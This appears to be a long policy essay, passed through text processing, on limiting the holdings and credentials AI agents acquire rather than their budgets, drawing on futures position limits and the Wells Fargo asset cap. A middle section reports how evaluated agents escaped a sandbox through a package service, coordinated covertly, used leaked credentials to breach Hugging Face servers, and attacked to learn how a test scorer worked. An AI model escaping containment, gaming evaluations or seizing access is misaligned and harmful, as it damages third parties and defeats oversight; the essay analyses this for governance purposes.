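# Limiting what AI agents acquire and change, instead of what they are given

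## What it means to cap outcomes instead of inputs

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment account. Most current agents are built around a language model. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a person states an objective in ordinary words, the model plans how to achieve it, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and feeds the results back so the plan can be revised. The deployer is the person or organisation that sets the agent to work and can be held legally responsible for it. This is often not the company that built the model.

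In 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, put an agent called Luna in charge of a real shop in the city. Luna runs on Anthropic's model Claude. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), the company set only two parameters, which were to spend less than $100,000 and to turn a profit. Luna chose the name, the logo and the goods, and hired two people.

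The 100,000 dollars is an input limit, a cap on what an agent receives or may use. Other input limits are a maximum running time, a maximum number of steps and a list of permitted tools. An outcome limit is a cap on what an agent holds or has changed, whatever it started with. For Luna, an outcome limit might be a cap of 250,000 dollars on the shop's bank balance, or a cap of twenty on the number of outside services where the agent has a login. Neither of the two parameters is an outcome limit, so Luna could have multiplied its money many times over and stayed within both.

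Law already caps what some firms and traders may hold. For AI, the idea of capping outcomes has a separate history in alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) points out that a harmless goal can have a ruinous solution, as when a powerful system filters spam by shutting down the internet. The standard remedy is to add prohibitions, but the list grows with the system's abilities. The paper instead proposes giving the system its ordinary goal along with a penalty that rises the more it changes the world. A "small change" is hard to define, however, because every action, and every failure to act, has effects that spread indefinitely. What an agent holds and what it has changed are both outcomes, but money is far easier to measure because a bank balance is already a number.

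### Flows and stocks

A flow is an amount over a period, such as spending per month. A stock is an amount at a moment, such as the balance on the last day of the month. An identity connects the two:

holdings at the end = holdings at the start + receipts − payments

An agent's holdings are the money, accounts, credentials and computing power it controls at a given moment, so they are a stock. A spending cap limits only a flow, the agent's payments. Because it doesn't limit receipts, it doesn't limit how much the agent can end up holding. Running time, measured in hours used, is also a flow, and a list of permitted tools is neither a flow nor a stock.

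Some experiments with shopkeeping agents already limit or measure a stock, in this case the agent's money balance. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month and told it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. That rule limits a stock, but it sets a minimum instead of a maximum. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. The main score is the agent's final money balance, averaged over five runs. The balance is easy to measure because the simulation contains every account the agent could have, an advantage no regulator has.

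### A shop that outgrows its budget

Suppose an owner gives an agent 500 dollars and 30 days to run a small online shop. The agent buys goods, sells them, and puts everything it takes back into more goods. Every three days its money grows by 20 percent, after postage, fees and other costs. It has 600 dollars after three days, 720 after six and 1,244 at the halfway point. Thirty days hold ten such rounds, so it finishes with

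500 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 3,096 dollars.

Along the way it has opened 12 accounts at outside services, such as a payment processor, a marketplace, suppliers and an advertising platform, and has rented some computing power to run its price comparisons.

The owner's budget was 500 dollars, and the agent never exceeded it. After the first round, it was spending the shop's own takings. Its purchases over the month totaled about 12,979 dollars, roughly 26 times the budget. By the end of the month it controlled 3,096 dollars, a little over six times the budget, along with a dozen accounts and a machine to run on. Many owners would be delighted, but someone who had read only the budget would not have known that the agent would end up controlling all this.

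The example's starting sum is close to that of the original Vending-Bench, where, The Decoder reports, an agent starts with 500 dollars and pays a fee of 2 dollars a day. The growth rate is a generous assumption. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later contest between three models with competing machines, in which Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, 11,182 dollars after a simulated year. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy in Vending-Bench 2 could reach about 63,000 dollars. Luna's shop, which has real rent and real customers, was losing money by September 2026, according to SFGate's account of a visit, relayed in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A ceiling on holdings would not have affected it. The example concerns the less common case in which the agent does well.

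### Why an agent may gather more than its task needs

The shop agent has an obvious reason to gather money, since its owner wants a profit. Agents with quite different tasks may have a reason too, because money, computing power and access are useful for almost any goal. Theorists use the term instrumental convergence for this tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same means. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot that wants only to win games of chess. The robot needs computing power for its search, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it acquires subgoals that have nothing to do with chess. Omohundro extends this reasoning to breaking into computers and robbing banks. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, go further and argue that money and energy are essential for any goal, and that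 an AI cannot run without computing power. A goal such as winning at chess also sets no limit on how much is enough, so the agent may keep gathering resources well past what a person would think the task required.

Part of this argument is a theorem in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). Let Π₁ be the set of plans open to an agent now, and Π₂ a larger set that contains all of them. If the old plans keep their value and remain available without extra expense or effort, the best expected result over Π₂ is at least as good as the best over Π₁. The paper adds that obtaining and using resources usually takes money or effort, which the comparison has to include. Each of the shop's 12 accounts makes new plans possible, but also brings fees, terms of service and a password to protect.

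Several philosophers think the usual conclusion depends largely on ignoring those costs. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates the claim that something would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become one because the time and the risk of failure matter more to him than the money. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, because hoarding would delay the delivery. When he models an agent with randomly drawn desires, he finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later, but none towards acquiring resources as such. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that evidence for mild acquisitiveness is poor evidence for the extreme kind, since most people pursue some money,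 few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. Tarsney defends a weaker form of convergence. He argues that power, which he defines formally, is a convergent goal, but that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. The prediction is more useful for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which a shopkeeper does not have.

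The case for an outcome limit doesn't depend much on who is right about what agents with unknown goals will tend to do. A ceiling on holdings applies to an agent that has 3,096 dollars for any reason, including that its owner told it to make money. The sceptics' arguments do bear on whether the ceiling is worth having. If Gallow and Thorstad are right, agents sent on small errands will rarely come near it, and keeping the records may cost more than the protection is worth. But agents told to earn, trade or recruit accumulate things as part of their job, so the case for limiting them doesn't require settling the philosophical dispute.

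### Five tests for a measurable limit

A regulator or court can enforce a ceiling only on a quantity whose amount it can establish. A quantity is legally measurable if it passes five tests, so that two independent assessors with the same records would reach the same finding. Ordinary rules illustrate each test.

1. The definition leaves no room for discretion. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a number, and a car is either above it or not. A duty to drive with reasonable care is also law, and courts apply it every day, but two judges can look at the same bend taken at the same speed and disagree. "No more than 1,000 dollars in the shop's accounts" is like the speed limit. "No more resources than the task reasonably requires" is like the duty of care.

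2. The quantity is visible in records. A small business that must register for a sales tax once its turnover passes a threshold can find its turnover in invoices and bank statements, and so can the tax office. Cash tips are just as easy to define, and they leave so little trace that collecting tax on them is notoriously hard. The shop's balance appears on a statement. An account that the agent opened in the second week with a new email address may appear only in the files of the service that granted it.

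3. The records lead to an agent and a deployer. A speed camera would be useless without number plates, because a photograph of a speeding car fines nobody until a register connects the plate with a keeper. Arbel and colleagues call the equivalent for AI "thin" identity, the tying of every action an AI takes to some human principal, and compare it with the rules that make banks identify their customers. They imagine a household that lets an assistant improve its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, these consult other companies' models, and three months later the FBI wants to know who got into a defence contractor's network. Even a single agent can be awkward. Andon Labs signed Luna's lease, at 7,500 dollars a month for three years according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), which comes to 270,000 dollars. The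 company also supplied the credit card and formally employs the staff. The deployer is easy to find, but an inspector who listed only what Luna owns on paper would have an empty list.

4. A second assessor gets the same figure. If the police weigh a lorry and find it over the limit, the driver can ask for another weighbridge, and the two readings should agree within a known tolerance. House values for a property tax do worse. The definition may look exact (the price a willing buyer would pay), and two competent valuers will still come back with different numbers. The shop's cash is like the lorry. Its unsold goods, if the month had ended with a full storeroom, would be more like the house.

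5. The quantity is hard to manipulate. Drivers brake for a speed camera and accelerate once they are past it, which is why some roads have cameras that time each car between two distant points. Businesses near a tax threshold split themselves into two companies, each safely below. The shop offers both openings. An inspector who checked the cash just after the agent had restocked on day 27 would have found nothing, since 2,580 dollars had just turned into goods. And under a ceiling of 1,000 dollars per agent, four agents with 774 dollars each would all comply.

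It is hard to make a limit both exact and resistant to manipulation, because an exact line is easy to stop just short of. When a business splits in two to stay under a tax threshold, tax authorities treat the halves as one business, but somebody has to judge whether they really are halves. Likewise, the shop could set an exact ceiling for each agent, which is easy to dodge, or a ceiling for all agents working together, which is harder to dodge but requires someone to decide what counts as working together.

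## Checking what budgets, time limits and tool permissions already bound

Owners already commonly restrain AI agents by setting a money budget, capping tokens or steps, setting a time limit, or allowing only certain tools. These are all input limits, and each guarantees something about how a run can end. For many agents that guarantee may be enough, and an outcome limit would add only paperwork.

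### Three wordings of a money limit

"The agent has a budget" can mean several things. Suppose the owner of the online shop writes the limit in one of three ways, and the shop's money again grows by 20 percent every three days for 30 days.

| Wording | When it binds | What the agent holds |
|---|---|---|
| The owner puts in at most 500 dollars | Never | 3,096 dollars on day 30 |
| The agent buys goods for at most 500 dollars in total | After the first round, on day 3 | 600 dollars from day 3 onwards |
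| The agent holds at most 1,000 dollars | After the fourth round, on day 12 | About 1,037 dollars when the limit binds |

The first wording is what a budget ordinarily means, but it soon stops limiting what the agent can spend, because the shop earns its own revenue. It does protect the owner from losing more than 500 dollars, unless the agent can run up debts in the owner's name, for instance with a supplier who ships now and bills in 30 days.

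The second wording stops the shop after one batch of goods, because the agent has no allowance left for restocking. The final sum is small only because the margin was small. If the first batch had sold for five times its cost, the agent would have held 2,500 dollars without breaking the rule. Money can also arrive without any purchase, as a commission, a customer's deposit or a gift, and a cap on purchases doesn't limit that money. The rule also cuts the owner's profit from 2,596 dollars to 100.

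Under the third wording the balance runs 600, 720, 864 and then 1,037 dollars, so the agent passes the ceiling by about 37 dollars. It must then stop trading or hand over the surplus, depending on the rule. The ceiling works whatever the margin is, so whoever writes the limit doesn't have to predict it. At 50 percent a round, the agent would pass the ceiling after the second round, with 1,125 dollars. These figures count the money only once the goods have sold, and a real rule would also need a way to value unsold goods.

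In terms of the accounting identity from the first section, neither of the first two wordings caps receipts. The identity also shows that a plain budget is enough when an agent has no way to receive money, because the agent can then never hold more than it started with. Many errands meet this condition. If someone gives an agent a 300-dollar prepaid card to book a hotel room, and no account that anyone could pay into, the agent can never hold more than 300 dollars.

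### Tokens, steps and hours

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A step is one round of deciding what to do and doing it. A token limit caps the computation a run can use, and so most of its running cost. A step limit caps the number of actions. Neither limits the size of an action. One step can be a payment of $3 or $30,000, and an agent can take ten thousand steps and achieve nothing.

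A time limit caps how long the agent runs. For a business that grows steadily, it limits holdings to a predictable amount only if someone knows the growth rate beforehand. If the limit were 60 days instead of 30, the shop would end with about 19,169 dollars. An owner who had expected growth of 10 percent a round instead of 20 would have predicted about 1,297 dollars for day 30, which is too low even though the agent stopped on time.

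Time and token limits stop the agent, but they don't close anything it has opened. On day 31 the shop still has 12 accounts with working passwords, and the rented machine keeps running and billing until somebody cancels it. If the owner then gives those passwords to a second agent, it begins where the first one stopped, with a new time limit.

### Tool permissions

A list of permitted tools limits the kinds of actions an agent can take. An agent without a payment tool can't pay anyone directly, however many steps it takes. Of the four input limits, this one can rule out the most, because leaving out a single tool removes a whole class of outcomes.

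A list of permitted tools does little to limit amounts. An agent with a marketplace login can post one listing or ten thousand. The agent's access also tends to grow beyond what the list's author intended, because some tools can be used to get others. With a browser and an email address, an agent can sign up for most services that accept an email address, and each new account lets it do more. A shop owner might approve three tools and end the month with an agent that can use a dozen services.

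All of this assumes that the restriction works, so that an agent denied network access cannot reach the network. In July 2026 that assumption failed on a large scale.

### What OpenAI's agents acquired at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. It had placed the agents in an isolated environment with no direct internet access, though they could install software packages through an internal service. For the test, it had also turned off some of the safeguards used in its products, to see what the models could do at full strength.

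The agents had plenty of time and computation. OpenAI gave them varying allowances of reasoning tokens, which a model uses to work through a problem before it acts, and some allowances were far larger than its customers can get. Three outside researchers, two from METR, which tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices over six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with varying budgets and that many ran for several days. OpenAI withheld some of the figures as intellectual property, so outsiders can't compare the budgets with what the agents achieved.

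About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another through the package service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

On July 10 one agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. OpenAI counts 14 credentials, all with permission to write to the platform, whereas Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. By July 13 the agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and had full control of at least one. They also had administrator-level access to a connected group of machines, had downloaded four private code repositories, and held credentials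 for the company's private network, cloud services and internal messaging. They went from first gaining access to one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

The agents also used a storage account belonging to a customer of one unnamed service and a rented machine belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. During the cleanup, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. A limit on the agents' bank balances would not have caught any of this, because none of it is money, but a limit on credentials or machines would have been exceeded many times over.

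Of the input limits, the network restriction failed completely, while the token budgets seem to have held for each agent. But the work continued beyond any one agent's budget. About ten hours after one agent started the main message board, another joined with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The first agent sent the newcomer its notes, and the newcomer became the main organiser of the agents' joint projects, sending about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents running low on tokens volunteered, sometimes under pressure from others, for experiments likely to ruin their own runs.

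Ending the runs didn't take back what the agents had gained either. Early on July 12 a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all those the investigators ranked as leading coordinators of the attack. The rest kept their access until Hugging Face locked them out the next day. On July 19, in a separate test, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's package service and used it to make themselves administrators of that service again.

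It also took time to establish whose agents these were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described more than 17,000 recorded events in the attacker's log. The company could list much of what the intruder had touched and had found no sign of tampering with the public models, but its records had not yet led it to the deployer or the model behind the attack. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, a week after the breach, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

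### Why it happened

OpenAI attributes the incident to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models that keep trying for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew new ones in. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board. Agents with more reasoning tokens were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI classes the behaviour as reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend, and says the agents were looking for the solutions online.

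Wijk and colleagues agree about the impossible tasks but give a different main motive. Within hours of meeting on the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They worried that an automated scorer might read the record of their actions and reject an answer they had not earned, and they attacked Hugging Face chiefly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the answers the agents already had would have passed.

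The incident also bears on whether agents gather more than their task needs. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as showing an interest in the scorer, and 66 as showing a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. These labels are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the incident, and the investigators had no time to check its labels carefully. Still, agents whose only assignment was to pass a test ended up with a large stock of access that the test did not require. There were many of these agents and their budgets were unusually large, so their situation was very different from that of a single agent on a simple errand, such as fetching milk.

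The scale was exceptional, but agents had got around their limits before. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### The case for input limits

Input limits may still be useful. OpenAI's finding about reasoning tokens suggests that smaller allowances would have kept more agents off the message board. That would have lowered the odds of an attack without capping what a successful attack could acquire.

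Input limits also have practical advantages that would be hard to match with a ceiling on holdings. The deployer can set them before the agent starts, and software can enforce them without an inspector. A prepaid card declines any payment that would exceed its balance, and a step counter ends the run at the last permitted step. Compliance is also easy to prove, because the limit and the amount used are often in the same log, on a system that the deployer or its supplier controls. Proving what an agent holds may require searching for accounts at services the deployer has never heard of.

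Limits on access also act earlier than a ceiling on credentials, which can be broken only once an agent has some, and a single stolen credential may be enough to do damage. Unsurprisingly, OpenAI responded to the incident largely by tightening what its agents can reach. It is restricting outgoing connections to approved destinations and now requires risky code to run inside isolated virtual machines. Two separate layers of network control surround those machines, so that if one fails, the other should still block the way out. OpenAI has also expanded the automated monitoring of its models' reasoning. It estimates, with hindsight, that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Assessing these remedies was outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigators' work.

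Well-enforced input limits are probably sufficient for an agent that has a short task and no way to receive anything, and they certainly take less work than limiting what it acquires and changes. The harder cases are agents that trade or recruit, which must be able to receive things to do their job, and agents that get past the enforcement.

### Limiting an agent's authority

Some recent proposals go beyond budgets and would have the law restrict the capabilities or permissions of AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill in the US Congress to bar developers from building systems that surpass human cognition and performance. Gleb Tsipursky, who advises organisations on adopting AI, argues in Common Dreams that Congress should add a more immediate rule governing what agents are allowed to do. He says lawmakers can regulate concrete powers, such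 as credentials, network access, the ability to run code and permission to spend money, without first agreeing on what counts as superintelligence. He thinks a threshold based on test scores would lead to years of argument about definitions while companies carried on deploying. "Authority is easier to observe," he writes, since a system either can or can't reach a protected database.

Under his scheme, agents with more authority would need stronger safeguards. An assistant that summarises memos would face light rules, while an agent that can log in to live systems, make purchases or change infrastructure would need isolated environments, limited credentials, human approval for major actions, full logging and a reliable way to shut it down.

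Judged by the five tests, this is much better than a limit on intelligence. The deployer writes the permission list, and two inspectors who read it will find the same entries. But the list records only the authority that somebody granted. In the Hugging Face incident, Tsipursky's main example, the agents' permissions gave them no direct access to the internet. An inspector who read those permissions on July 7 would have put the agents in a low tier for network access, but by July 11 they were running commands on another company's servers. Whether a system can reach a database is a yes-or-no question, but the answer can change during the run. To notice the change, the inspector has to check the agent's current access, and a rule about current access is already an outcome limit on credentials. Tsipursky partly anticipates the problem, since he also wants evaluators to test whether agents seek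 greater privileges.

Authority tiers do not limit amounts either. The shop agent is allowed to buy, sell and open accounts from its first day to its last, so it stays in the same tier whether it holds 500 dollars or 3,096.

### Limiting an agent's "agency"

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose regulating agency as a trait of the system itself. They treat it as separate from intelligence and divide it into three components. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and decision patterns across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking a human. Goal persistence is how hard it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail.

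To measure these, they would train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a trait from the numbers inside a model while it runs. The same method would let an operator turn the trait up or down, by repeatedly changing the model's internal state:

h ← h + αv

h is the internal state at one layer of the model, v is the direction in that state associated with the trait, and α is how strongly h is pushed in that direction. A second probe measures the trait's current score, and a controller adjusts α until the score reaches a chosen target between −1 and 1. Boddy and Joseph compare the result to a volume dial.

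With a numerical score, regulators could require testing before deployment and set different limits for different fields. An agent in critical infrastructure, for example, might have to score low on rigidity and independence but could score high on persistence, for reliability. Insurers could charge more for riskier settings. For the gravest dangers, the law would set a fixed ceiling, like emission standards or thresholds for nuclear material, and nobody could develop or deploy a system above it.

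The incident gives some support to the idea of a ceiling on persistence. OpenAI had trained the internal research model for persistence, among other things, and names that trait as one of the causes. But a ceiling would make agents less useful on long and difficult work, which depends on persistence.

The measurement is the weaker part of the proposal. Boddy and Joseph describe a method but report no test of it. They say it needs validation across different kinds of agent, and they don't claim that their three components are enough. The score depends on the scenarios used to train the probe and calibrate its scale, so two assessors who chose different scenarios might get different scores for the same agent unless the law specified which scenarios to use. Reading a probe also requires access to the model's internals, so a shop owner who rents a model over the internet would have to rely on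 the developer's figure.

Even a perfect score would not limit how much an agent holds. A shop agent that asks its owner about every purchase and gives up easily can still make 20 percent every three days if the goods sell well. The ceiling would also apply to each agent separately. At Hugging Face, about 700 agents took part, and when one ran short of budget, another could continue from its notes, so the group was more persistent than any single agent.

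## How existing law caps what a firm or trader may hold

Some legal caps on what firms and traders may hold are worded precisely enough to copy. In the United States, for example, the Federal Reserve capped one bank's assets from 2018 to 2025, and federal rules now cap commodity traders' positions. In the nineteenth century, states capped the capital and land of corporations, but they later abandoned the practice.

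### One bank's total assets

On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve, which supervises large US banking groups, ordered Wells Fargo to stop growing. The bank's staff had opened accounts that customers never asked for. According to the Federal Reserve (2018), the company had put growth first without managing its main risks, and the restriction would last until its governance and controls improved.

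The ceiling is in paragraph 5 of the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018). That paragraph contains no dollar amount. It points to one line of form FR Y-9C, the financial statement that bank holding companies already file, and adopts whatever total the company had reported there for December 31, 2017. The Los Angeles Times' *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses* (2018) put that total at $1.95 trillion. On the last day of each quarter, starting with June 30, 2018, the company had to satisfy

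(assets this quarter + assets last quarter) ÷ 2 ≤ total reported for December 31, 2017.

The two figures on the left come from the part of the form that reports quarterly averages. They are consolidated, meaning they combine the parent company and its subsidiaries and leave out what these owe one another. Moving a loan from one subsidiary to another therefore does not change them. Nobody had to invent a valuation method, because the bank's accountants already had one.

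Averaging lets the bank exceed the ceiling temporarily. With a ceiling of $1,950 billion, a bank that averaged $1,900 billion in one quarter could average $2,000 billion in the next, but would then have to return to $1,900 billion. Averaging also makes the test harder to evade. If the bank sold $90 billion of assets on the last day of June and bought them back on July 1, the two-quarter average of daily balances would fall by only about $0.5 billion. Under a test of the June 30 balance alone, the sale would have hidden the full $90 billion.

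The order did not prohibit any line of business, so the bank could choose what to shrink. *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues* reports the bank's estimate that the cap would reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million, or 1.5 to 1.9 percent of its 2017 earnings. The bank planned to reduce corporate deposits and trading assets so that its core businesses could keep growing.

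The order had no exceptions at first, although the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco could approve an excess in writing beforehand. In April 2020, during the pandemic, Congress's $350 billion programme of small-business loans was under way, and Wells Fargo, a major lender to small firms, announced that the cap left it room for only $10 billion of applications, as Price reported for Reuters. Three days later, the Federal Reserve's *Amendment of Consent Order* (2020) allowed the bank to stop counting these loans toward the cap immediately. The bank could also exclude loans under a second programme, for small and medium-sized businesses, once the two sides had agreed in writing how to treat the income. It had to pass its processing fees from the excluded loans to the Treasury or an approved non-profit organisation, in cash, within 45 days of the end of each quarter.

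The exclusion was easy to write because every loan in it belonged to a named government programme, so an examiner could identify the loans in the bank's books without asking why the bank had made them. Taking away the fees removed most of the bank's reason to try to fit other loans into the exclusion. The Federal Reserve (2020) also explained that the restriction capped the size of the balance sheet and did not prevent any type of activity.

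The cap lasted far longer than Wells Fargo had hoped. On the night of the 2018 order, its chief executive, Tim Sloan, suggested that the bank might resolve the regulator's concerns by September 30 of that year (American Banker, *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?*). The Federal Reserve removed the cap in an order dated May 30, 2025 (*Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order*, 2025) and announced the removal on June 3 (*Wells Fargo is no longer subject to the asset growth restriction*, 2025). It ended the rest of the 2018 action on March 5, 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

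Anyone with the two forms could check whether the bank was under the ceiling, but the regulator had to judge whether it had earned release. The bank had to submit plans that the regulator found "acceptable", carry them out, and complete an independent review to the regulator's satisfaction, so an outsider could not have worked out the release date from public figures.

The order set no fine for exceeding the ceiling. If progress was unsatisfactory, the Federal Reserve could add further restrictions or take any other action the law allowed. The cap was itself a penalty for earlier conduct, and Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) calls it unprecedented. A single case can show that a regulator can measure and maintain such a cap, but it is weak evidence on whether the cap improved the bank, because the same order also demanded new plans and outside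 reviews, and the bank was replacing four of its directors.

### Positions in commodity futures

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a standard amount of something, such as 5,000 bushels of wheat, at a set price on a later date. Most traders close their positions before delivery. But if one trader holds contracts to buy far more wheat than the sellers can deliver, the sellers may have to pay that trader almost any price to get out of their contracts. US law directs the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, to set whatever limits on speculative positions it finds necessary to prevent what the CFTC's *Part 150, Position Limits* calls "the harms caused by excessive speculation".

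Under *Limits on Positions*, Part 150 of Title 17 of the Code of Federal Regulations, no person may "hold or control" more than a listed number of contracts, "net long or net short". Opposite positions cancel, so a trader who is long 900 contracts and short 400 has a net position of 500. In the spot month, the last days before a contract expires, contracts settled by physical delivery and contracts settled in cash no longer cancel each other. Otherwise a trader could build up a large claim on actual wheat and offset it with cash-settled contracts.

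Options, which give a right to buy or sell without the duty, count toward the limit according to how much their value moves with the contract's price. If each of 100 options gains 40 cents when a contract gains a dollar, they count as 40 contracts. The trader's calculation must be "economically reasonable and analytically supported", so two firms may get slightly different answers. A trader whose options go over the limit only because their sensitivity to the price has changed gets one business day to reduce the position, except on the last day of trading.

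#### How the CFTC sets the number

The limits for the spot month depend on deliverable supply, the amount of a commodity that sellers could realistically deliver under the contract. FundApps' *CFTC position limits changes part 2*, from a company that sells compliance software, gives the rule of thumb as 25 percent or less of estimated deliverable supply. If sellers could deliver 12 million bushels of wheat, then

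0.25 × 12,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 600 contracts.

Estimating supply takes judgement, since someone has to decide which warehouses count and how much of the grain in them is really for sale. The exchanges provide the estimates, along with their methods and data, and the CFTC turns the result into a fixed number in an appendix. *Position Limits for Derivatives*, the CFTC's January 2021 rule, did this for 25 contracts. The argument about how much is too much therefore takes place before anybody is accused of a violation, and a trader only has to compare two whole numbers, the position and the limit.

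A fixed limit can go out of date if a harvest fails, so some limits change. FIA's *Little News is Good News* (2026), a presentation by the futures industry's trade association, lists a limit of 600 contracts for Chicago Board of Trade wheat, except in May, when the exchange recalculates it from the latest published count of grain stocks. The limit for live cattle falls from 600 contracts to 300 and then to 200 as expiry approaches. The risk of a squeeze is greatest near delivery, and only nine agricultural contracts have a federal limit outside the spot month.

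Exchanges also have a softer control called position accountability. A trader can exceed the accountability level without breaking a rule, but the exchange may then ask about the position and tell the trader to stop adding to it or to reduce it in an orderly way.

#### Whose positions count together

A trader could otherwise get around a limit of a quarter of the supply by trading through four companies, so the regulations require aggregation, which means adding connected holdings together before comparing them with the cap. Traders must include every account whose trading they control and every account in which they have an ownership interest of 10 percent or more. The rules treat people who act together under an agreement, even an unspoken one, as one person. Anyone who controls several accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies" must add those together too.

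The 10 percent rule applies to many firms that have nothing to do with each other's trading, such as an investment company with a stake in a grain merchant. Such firms can keep separate totals if neither knows the other's trading decisions, they use separately developed trading systems, and they don't share the employees who make the decisions. Proving this independence takes more work than checking ownership, because the firms also need written procedures to keep the information apart, including separate physical locations. Originally a firm had to file a notice to claim this exemption. Since 2017 CFTC staff have excused firms from filing unless the CFTC or an exchange asks for the notice, and in July 2025 they extended that relief again.

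The rules also have a deliberate gap for natural gas. The federal limit on cash-settled contracts applies to each exchange separately. A trader can hold 2,000 contracts on each of three exchanges and another 2,000 in private swaps, or 8,000 in all, if the exchanges' own limits permit it.

#### The exemption for hedging

Many large holders of futures use them to reduce risk. A company that stores five million bushels of wheat loses money if the price falls. It can sell 1,000 futures contracts, which gain about as much as the stored wheat loses. This position exceeds a 600-contract limit, but the company is not speculating. To qualify as a genuine hedge, a position must stand in for a transaction in the physical market, be a sensible way to reduce price risk in running a business, and arise from a possible change in the value of something the business owns, owes or provides. If the same company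 sold 3,000 contracts, the last 2,000 would not correspond to any wheat and would not qualify.

The hedging exemption depends on a trader's purpose, which is harder to observe than the number of contracts held, so the regulations rely mostly on paperwork. An appendix lists standard types of hedge that are automatically exempt from the federal limit, though the trader must still ask the exchange for an exemption from its own limit. For other hedges, the trader must apply in advance and describe the physical business behind the position. If the need was sudden, the trader can apply afterwards, within five business days. The trader must keep full records of the related physical business, and the CFTC can later withdraw its recognition of the hedge. Anyone who wilfully uses a hedge to get round the limits loses the exemption.

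#### Penalties and disputes

Breaking a position limit is a strict liability offence, so it is punishable regardless of intent, and a breach during the day counts even if the trader is back under the limit by evening. In October 2025 the exchange operator CME fined a retail trader $20,000 for an intraday breach that had made no profit. In other cases the exchange also takes the gain. In September 2024 the operator ICE fined a trading firm $450,000 and made it hand over $5 million for exceeding its limits and lacking proper systems to prevent that. The same month the CFTC fined a commodity marketer $1.5 million for holding more than 2,000 contracts in two delivery months without a valid exemption. The CFTC also complained that the company had no system to warn managers when a limit was near. FIA lists about a dozen such cases since 2021, which is decent evidence that regulators can detect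 breaches, though the number they miss is unknown.

The limits also cover private swaps that are "economically equivalent" to a futures contract, a definition that has caused trouble for years. The material terms of the two must be identical, and FIA reads this narrowly, so that a swap settled in cash doesn't match a futures contract settled in wheat or oil, even if the price is the same. In July 2022 the head of the CFTC division responsible informally gave a broader reading. FIA and another trade body petitioned for a ruling that December, and by March 2026 the CFTC had not acted on the petition. FIA represents the firms that would have to comply, so its reading is unsurprising, but its complaint that companies must choose a definition for themselves seems fair. Two careful compliance officers could disagree about whether the same swap counts, which the first of the five tests is meant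 to prevent.

British rules due to take effect on July 6, 2026 replace position limits on all commodity derivatives with limits on 14 critical contracts and those related to them. Exchanges will set the limits instead of the regulator.

### The capital and land of corporations

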